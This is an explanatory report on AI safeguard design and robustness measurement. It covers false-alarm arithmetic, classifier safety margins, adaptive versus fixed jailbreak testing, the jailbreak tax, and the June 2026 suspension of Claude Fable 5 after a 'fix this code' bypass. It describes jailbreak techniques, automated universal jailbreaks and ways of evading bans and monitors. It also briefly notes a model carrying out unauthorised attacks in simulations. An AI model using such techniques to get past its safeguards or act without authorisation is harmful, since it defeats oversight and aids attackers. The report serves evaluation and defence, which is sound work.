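*harmful requests blocked = 0.95 × 100 = 95*

*harmless requests blocked = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000*

Only about one in 106 blocked requests is harmful. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change this, but halving the false alarm rate would spare about 5,000 users a mistaken refusal. On the same 10 million requests, the prototype's 44% refusal rate would mean 4.4 million refusals, while the 2026 system's 0.05% rate would mean about 5,000.

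At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes requests that the company meant to block, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also counts whole sessions, so it is not comparable with a percentage of queries. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it for a false-alarm rate and reported that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards considerably more often than that. Both claims could be right, since an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for people whose daily work resembles what the filter looks for.

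### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks other harmless requests on purpose, as part of its safety margin. A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering this threshold widens the margin.

The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. Suppose a plainly dangerous request scores 0.9 and a disguise lowers its score to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 blocks it, so the attacker needs a much better disguise, but this also blocks an innocent question that scores 0.3.

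For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses are professional tasks such as authorised break-ins. The classifiers are meant to block both. Low-risk dual uses include looking for software flaws that other available models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. Benign uses include fixing known flaws and studying for a professional certificate. Any blocks on these are mistakes or side effects of the margin.

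Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and chose a wide one again for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking. A classifier that Anthropic added after a suspension in June 2026 flags even more coding requests that are harmless.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked nearly all biology questions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that dangerous and beneficial work can look alike. For example, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. By August 2026 this had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier.

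The improvement suggests that much of the original margin existed because the classifier could not yet tell similar requests apart, and that developers can narrow a margin without simply accepting more risk. The trend continued in November, when early tests of Fable 5.2 showed 55% fewer blocked requests overall, according to Pogorelec. Outsiders cannot easily check whether protection stayed as strong, because they do not know how many dangerous requests get through.

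### Patterns across many requests

Even a strong set of filters will eventually fail if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 2% in 20 attempts and 63% in 1,000. A company that bans an account after 20 blocked attempts therefore makes the attacker's task much harder, as long as the attacker cannot easily open another account.

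The company has to look at many requests together to notice repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Mosaic prompts and spying and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that look unremarkable individually. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days so that it can detect patterns across requests.

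False alarms make it risky to ban people after a single flag. In the example of ten million requests, this could ban about 105 innocent users for every guilty one. False alarms also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people rather than at random, so waiting for several flags would not solve the problem. For example, a security analyst who asks about software flaws all day may collect more flags than a careful criminal.

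Human reviewers can examine the context of ambiguous requests. The Frontier Model Forum considers people better than automated systems at judging these requests, at least for now, but notes that human review is slow and that users may not want strangers reading their conversations. It also describes responses ranging from blocking one answer or ending a session to informing the police in severe cases.

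### Identity checks and restricted release

Banning an account does little to stop someone who can easily open another. In the example above, an attacker who gets 20 attempts per account and needs about 1,000 would have to open about 50 accounts, which is easy if each requires only an email address and difficult if each requires proof of identity. Identity checks are still limited. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

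Identity checks also let a company relax other safeguards for people it trusts. Anthropic gives selected cyberdefenders Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. At the launch, it planned a similar programme to give a few biologists Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Someone who stole an account from either programme would therefore avoid the safeguards against only one kind of danger. The company has since opened a verification programme for life scientists, with safeguards that allow more biology.

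None of these outer layers protects an open model once someone has downloaded it, because that person can run it without the filters and no company can monitor their use or ban them.

### Who bears the cost

Security professionals lose the most from broad filters. The cybersecurity classifier covers the whole course of an attack, including surveying a network and moving through it (The Hacker News, 2026), and an authorised test involves the same steps. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent blocks even on routine security tasks, and advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, at launch, Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards intervened.

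Storing conversations also raises privacy concerns. The 30-day rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it affected organisations that had arranged for the company to keep nothing. Banks, law firms and hospitals hold information that only certain people may see. Anthropic responded that its staff cannot read stored conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can examine flagged ones, and that it logs all access.

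Many of these customers still objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a September 2026 compromise that lets the data stay in storage the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems search the data and send any warnings to the customer's staff. The Stack reports that OpenAI presented similar technology at about the same time. The arrangement should work well against a thief who uses a company's stolen password, because the company wants to catch the thief. It would be much weaker if the customer itself were the attacker, so the protection depends heavily on which organisations qualify. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention.

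Anthropic argues that these drawbacks were worth accepting because the realistic alternative was a later release. Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. Also, when a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, so the loss is often small.

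Whether a filter is worthwhile also depends on how much harm it could prevent. In the example of ten million requests, the filter blocks about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if the harmful request would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if it would have produced a rude poem. It is also not worthwhile if the attacker can get the same help from another model, because the filter then blocks the 105 harmless requests without preventing any harm.

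Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks told SC Media that the filters are "speed bumps rather than barricades", which slow attackers but are unlikely to stop those with time and money. Anthropic largely accepts this description. It says it aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, so delay helps only if monitoring catches the attacker in the meantime.

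In cybersecurity, blocking defenders' requests can also help attackers, because defenders may then repair flaws later, while criminals with an unrestricted model are not delayed. Verified access reduces this problem for large organisations, but independent researchers and small firms, which also find and repair flaws, will probably have more trouble proving that they qualify.

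## What it means for a safeguard to be robust

Safeguards place a considerable burden on legitimate users, so it matters whether they stop attackers. A common way to check is to replay a collection of known jailbreaks and count how many still work. This test is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and a safeguard that fails it is plainly weak. Passing is weaker evidence of robustness, because real attackers notice what gets blocked and try something else.

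The two kinds of resistance are different quantities. Suppose a test uses *n* fixed attacks, *a₁* to *aₙ*, and *s(a)* is the share of harmful requests on which attack *a* works. The attack success rate is an average:

*success of known attacks = [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n*

An adaptive attacker cares only about the best attack that the available time, money and skill can produce:

*success of an adaptive attacker = the highest s(a) of any attack within reach*

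If a system completely blocks 999 of 1,000 known attacks but the last one works on every request, the average attack success rate is only 0.1%, even though anyone who finds that last attack will succeed every time. The most effective attack that someone could find may also be missing from the list.

### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers have already faced this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photo of a cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change too slight for people to notice, the classifier labels the photo as guacamole with 99% confidence.

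This problem has an exact form. Take a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, and let *δ* be a change to its pixels. The classifier *f* is robust on this picture if

*f(x + δ) = y for every δ that changes no pixel by more than 8/255*

That limit is about 3% of a pixel's full range. A classifier could meet this standard and still fail on larger changes, but the limit lets everyone measure the same thing.

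The way to attack such a classifier is also fairly clear. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase those errors. In principle, anyone who can train a classifier can therefore test its defences automatically.

Researchers kept publishing defences that others soon broke. Carlini gives the example of a paper from a leading computer security conference, whose defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack on a sample of them, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested that the attack was probably changing the pixels in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The defence had looked strong because its designers had tested it with an attack that did not work.

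The best defences fared better. Their accuracy under attack rose steadily until 2020, and at that rate it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead it levelled off, even though researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the subject by then. Carlini concedes that the task may have been too hard, since the attacker had full access to the model.

### Why language models are harder to test

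Text may be easier to defend than images, because a prompt of a thousand words offers far fewer possibilities than a picture with a million continuously variable numbers. But Carlini worries that nobody could tell whether a defence had succeeded. Carlini could judge a defence for an image classifier within two days, but did not think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why robustness is harder to judge in language models than in image classifiers. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and even people have trouble judging whether instructions for a bomb would work. Attacks on image classifiers are often limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255, but attacks on chatbots have no equivalent limit. The attacker may send any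 prompt, because a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb has failed whatever the prompt looked like. Some apparent successes still don't show that a safeguard failed, such as when a model repeats dangerous instructions that the user typed in and asked it to repeat.

Attacks on language models are also harder to search for than attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and see whether the classifier's error grows, but text consists of separate tokens, with no small steps between them. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches over text as close to random, and say that people usually found better attacks. People's advantage over automated search has since shrunk. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

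Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but an attack may fool the judge as well as the safeguard, so that a successful attack is counted as a failure. In the extreme case, a developer could use the same judge as an output filter. The system would then block every answer the judge labels harmful and get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many dangerous answers.

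Commercial models also change without notice. A company that learns of an attack will often block it, which protects users but prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment. Researchers may not be able to tell whether the company has made the system more robust overall or has only blocked the reported attack.

It is easy to overestimate how robust a defence is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most had reported success rates near zero.

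### What a single success rate leaves out

Two systems can have the same accurately measured attack success rate but give very different protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of a set of harmful requests. It might work every time on a tenth of them and never on the rest, so repeating it achieves nothing. Or it might have a 10% chance of working each time, on every request. An attacker who tries 50 times would then have a 99.5% chance of getting an answer to any given request.

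The attack success rate also depends on how long the attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. On single prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked about equally safe, with success rates of 2.19% and 2.74%. Over several turns, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. The multi-turn rate was more than 54 percentage points above the single-prompt rate for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but below it for three Amazon models. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning switched on, so a model's name alone doesn't identify which configuration a score describes.

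The number of attempts matters as much as their length. An attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts, provided the company allows that many. Suppose that each attempt also carries a 1% chance of a ban. Most attempts lead to neither a success nor a ban, and the attacker simply tries again. What matters is which happens first, and bans are ten times as likely:

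*chance of success before a ban = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%*

The filter is no more accurate than before, but the attacker's chance of success has fallen from 63% to 9%. An attacker with ten accounts would still have a 61% chance of succeeding with at least one.

Real jailbreak attempts affect one another. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The company also learns from earlier attempts and can respond to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company may monitor a suspicious-looking account more closely or apply stricter blocking before resorting to a ban. A success rate measured on isolated prompts captures neither effect.

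### Putting a price on a jailbreak

One alternative is to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to break a safeguard. The research nonprofit FAR.AI does this in its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026. Its testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published research and online forums. Some frame a request in a particular way, and others disguise it, add supporting material or follow up on the model's answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

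From these, Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations largely at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Testing all 1,500 on the full set of 360 harmful requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so they screened the combinations first. They tried each one on eight requests in each of the five domains and kept it in a domain only if it worked on at least four. A combination that works on 75% of requests in a domain has about a 97% chance of passing this screen. The remaining combinations then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 in the domain to count as universal.

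| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated floor $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated floor $14,200) |

On the two weaker models, the combinations an expert chose were much more effective than random ones. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. The two sets tended to succeed in the same places, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

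The $58 and $278 are averages, the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one jailbreak but will want it to be reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for each domain, which includes the cost of confirming a jailbreak and allows for near-duplicates. These estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening would pay several times more. The models ranked the same under every set of assumptions the researchers used, so the comparison is more reliable than the prices.

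The $14,200 figure had to be calculated differently, because the search found no universal jailbreaks and so gave no average cost per jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, since at that rate all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Timm and colleagues combined a limit of this kind with the cost of testing each attack, and concluded with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak by their method, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. This is a calculated minimum for one way of searching, not a sum that FAR.AI spent, and a different kind of attack could cost much less.

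The automated graders missed about 24% of the answers that people judged successful, and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and fall short of the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too low. But missed successes probably do not explain the zeros. People checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same companies as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. After a second review, they found no successful jailbreaks.

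The more important limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but its wording did not depend on the model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly adjust to a model's responses because these would have cost too much to run on this scale. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI likewise said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

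FAR.AI treats its leaderboard as a minimum standard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, for which there are defences that other companies already use. A company that fails has therefore neglected a weakness it could have fixed. The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are strong evidence that their safeguards were weak in July 2026, whereas those for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show only that a cheap and common kind of attack did not work.

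### Tests by experts who adapt

The UK AI Security Institute tests what FAR.AI left out. Its red-teamers study how a system responds, revise their attacks and record how long they need to develop a universal jailbreak. Safes are rated in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that produced answers to requests about biological misuse. On the second, experts had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The final jailbreaks worked about equally well, so their success rates would have shown almost no improvement in the safeguards, even though the effort needed to break them had increased roughly fortyfold. The institute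 expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

Time also has drawbacks as a measure. It depends on who does the testing, and it leaves out the years they spent learning how. It can also drop suddenly once a weakness is known. The first system took only ten minutes because someone had already found its weakness and published it. Seven hours is therefore how long the first attacker needs, and anyone who copies the jailbreak will need less time.

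The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. Some recent systems could be jailbroken with simple, widely available techniques, while others took specialists many hours. Defenses were usually strongest against biological misuse, which is consistent with the lack of universal biology jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. This supports the earlier evidence that robustness depends more on the developer than on the size of the model.

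In spring 2026 the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that a universal jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

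The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking the system again after OpenAI changed it. OpenAI's system card, published at the model's launch on 9 July 2026, confirms that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to then. Many took only hours to develop. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, with little apparent loss of ability. OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

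The same document illustrates the difference between a known attack and an adaptive one. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak from this search let the model complete 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the rate fell to 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them it fell to zero. The repair worked against this one attack, which OpenAI already knew about, but the institute's experts were still finding other ways around the safeguards.

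### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed the other

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, just after the launch, and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

FAR.AI's test recorded a failed attack only as a failure, whereas the institute's experts could find out why an attack had failed and change it. FAR.AI's expert raised the average success rate against every model but still found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so skill at combining familiar techniques was evidently not enough. The institute's experts probably succeeded by finding something new or by tailoring their attacks closely to OpenAI's defences.

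The institute's testers also had help that an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its safety policy, let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and showed them in real time how its classifiers had labelled each message. An outsider sees only that the system has blocked a request, and has to guess which safeguard was responsible. Authorised testers presumably do not have to worry about bans either. An attack that took the institute a few hours could therefore take a criminal much longer.

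Giving testers inside information does not make the test unrealistic, because attackers may have months to spend, and some of that information could leak or be discovered through careful probing. It also leaves testers more time to find weaknesses, which is what a developer wants before a launch. However, the number of hours the institute needed is not an estimate of how many an outsider would need.

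The tasks differed too. FAR.AI sent requests through a plain chat interface and graded the written answers. Some of the institute's jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools, and individual steps can look like ordinary security work. Cybersecurity also seems harder to monitor than biology. OpenAI reports that, on deliberately difficult test sets, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material but only 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity material.

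Timing may account for part of the difference. The institute attacked versions that OpenAI was still improving, and FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had responded to the institute's findings. Similarly, the institute broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, but the model withstood FAR.AI's combinations about two months later, after several updates. Repairs alone are unlikely to explain the results, because the institute found a new universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs. Adaptation and inside information seem more important, although neither test varied them separately.

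The comparison also shows that a price means little unless the method is known. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the six hours of work on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the floor that FAR.AI calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with the right skills and information may be able to break into a system for far less than a random search would cost. The leaderboard still reflects a real difference. One in 16 random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, so an attacker with suitable software needed hardly any expertise.

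### Results on newer models

OpenAI reports that, in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says the improvement also holds over longer tasks, citing internal and external testing.

This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, which are only one layer of the system. The result does not measure how long an expert would need to get past all the layers together. The requests the model still answers may also have something in common, and an attacker who found the pattern could succeed much more often than 8.5% of the time.

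*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, cover more of the new models. One of their scores measures how well a model withstands common jailbreaks and prompt injections. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92.00 and GPT-6 Luna 89.15, while Grok 4.7 scores slightly higher than both, at 93.31. Grok's developer may have improved its safeguards since version 4.5, or F5's attacks may be easier to resist than FAR.AI's combinations. Because the score is based on common attacks, it is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

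Evidence about adaptive attacks is scarcer. As of 26 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had not announced in its posts a safeguard test of any model newer than GPT-5.6. A September post examines GPT-6 Astra, but it covers attacks the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, a different problem from jailbreaking. Results on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards could still appear in a developer's system card, as those for GPT-5.6 did.

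## How serious a given jailbreak is

The effort needed to break a safeguard says little about the harm that follows. An expert might work for days on a jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would have found, while a simple trick might yield instructions for a weapon. The severity of a jailbreak is the harm it makes possible beyond what the attacker could already do. Most of this depends on capability gain, also called uplift:

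*capability gain = what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model − what the same attacker can do with the best other tools*

How much a jailbreak helps depends on the attacker. An answer that saves an expert an afternoon might let a beginner do something they couldn't do before. It also depends on how well the model works once jailbroken, and on what the attacker could do without the jailbreak. Attackers can do more without it whenever a company releases a better model or someone publishes a new hacking tool, so a jailbreak can become less serious without anyone fixing it.

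### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

Jailbreaks that make a model decode a disguised request can also make its answers worse, as Cunningham's team found with Claude Opus 4. Researchers call the loss a jailbreak tax:

*jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it*

For the two attacks in that team's test, the tax was 34% and 56%.

Nikolić and colleagues formalised the idea in 2025. They tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. The tax was close to zero for the attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, but over 90% for attacks in which another model rewrites the request. An attacker using a rewriting attack would get past the refusal, but the model could no longer do much. On that evidence, a developer might have counted the tax as one more layer of protection.

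*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether the tax also applies to stronger models. The team, all at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Of these, 19 hide the request in a cipher. The team tried the jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions that the models would also answer without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

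When jailbroken, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, lost 7.7% and still did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Ciphers account for much of the difference, since the stronger models could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The size of the tax can decide whether a jailbreak is worth using. Suppose a protected model scores 90 on some dangerous task, and the best unrestricted alternative scores 70. With a tax of 33.1%, the jailbroken model scores about 60, so the attacker would do better with the alternative. With a tax of 7.7%, it scores about 83 and outperforms the alternative.

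An attacker needs only one jailbreak that gets past the safeguards and leaves the model's abilities intact, so averages over many jailbreaks matter less. Most of the 28 did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, did. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. Some complex ciphers also got past the classifier more than half the time, but with them the model lost about a third of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the automated attack that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy more than other versions.

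The study measured evasion on harmful prompts and accuracy on harmless ones, so it does not directly show that anyone would get accurate answers about weapons. It also covers only one company's models. The performance loss was larger on tasks that need more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

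OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 left the model almost as good at cybersecurity tasks as it was without a jailbreak, even though cyberattacks are long tasks, where the tax could offer more protection than it does for biology questions. The tax evidently varies with the jailbreak as well as the task, so a developer can't assume that the next attacker's jailbreak will make the model much less capable. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies not rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

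### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had told the US government about the release several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

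On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself, and that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

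Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. According to the company source, at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide, and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

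### What Amazon found

The fullest outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic had asked her to review the report, so she was not chosen by both sides, although she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work and says that nobody could block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

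The same work can help an attacker look for weaknesses in other people's programs, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*. Anthropic says that in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, so Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same output.

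Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. In its tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after talking to technical staff involved in the dispute. He told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, and that the government had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. In an open letter that Stamos organised, nearly 150 security professionals conceded that models of Mythos's class are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that they are uniquely good at it.

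The letter is useful evidence about what other AI models can do, because the signatories use those models for security work. It is weaker evidence about what Amazon's report describes. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, and believed she was the only outside expert who had.

### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's side in a post on X, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when he refused. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that lets people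 operate a cyberweapon could not be serious.

Other officials gave further reasons. One told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

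Anthropic and Stamos compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce, while Sacks was concerned with what the safeguards were protecting. His concern has some merit, because if rewording a request was enough to get past one safeguard, officials could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker could do. Amazon had also used only known and planted flaws, so its test could not show what the same technique would find in unfamiliar code.

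But nobody has published evidence that the technique unlocked what made Mythos unusual, which Kahn describes as the ability to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help. Kahn writes that the jailbreak Moussouris described did not unlock this ability. Unless the other companies that called the White House found something worse, the known facts support Anthropic's view of the severity better than Sacks's.

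In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi concludes that there was no jailbreak at all, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when asked that Friday, because a government needs some deference when it asserts an emergency. Others doubted the government's motives. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

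### A new classifier and the return of Fable

The government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

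The main technical change was a new classifier trained to block Amazon's technique, and Anthropic says it succeeds in over 99% of cases. But blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were accurate, the classifier did very little to reduce what attackers could do.

The fix did make things worse for other users, because it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to do their defensive work with a more restricted model while attackers use whatever they like. The settlement included a fix with so little apparent benefit, which is a good argument for measuring severity before deciding on a response.

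### Anthropic's draft scale

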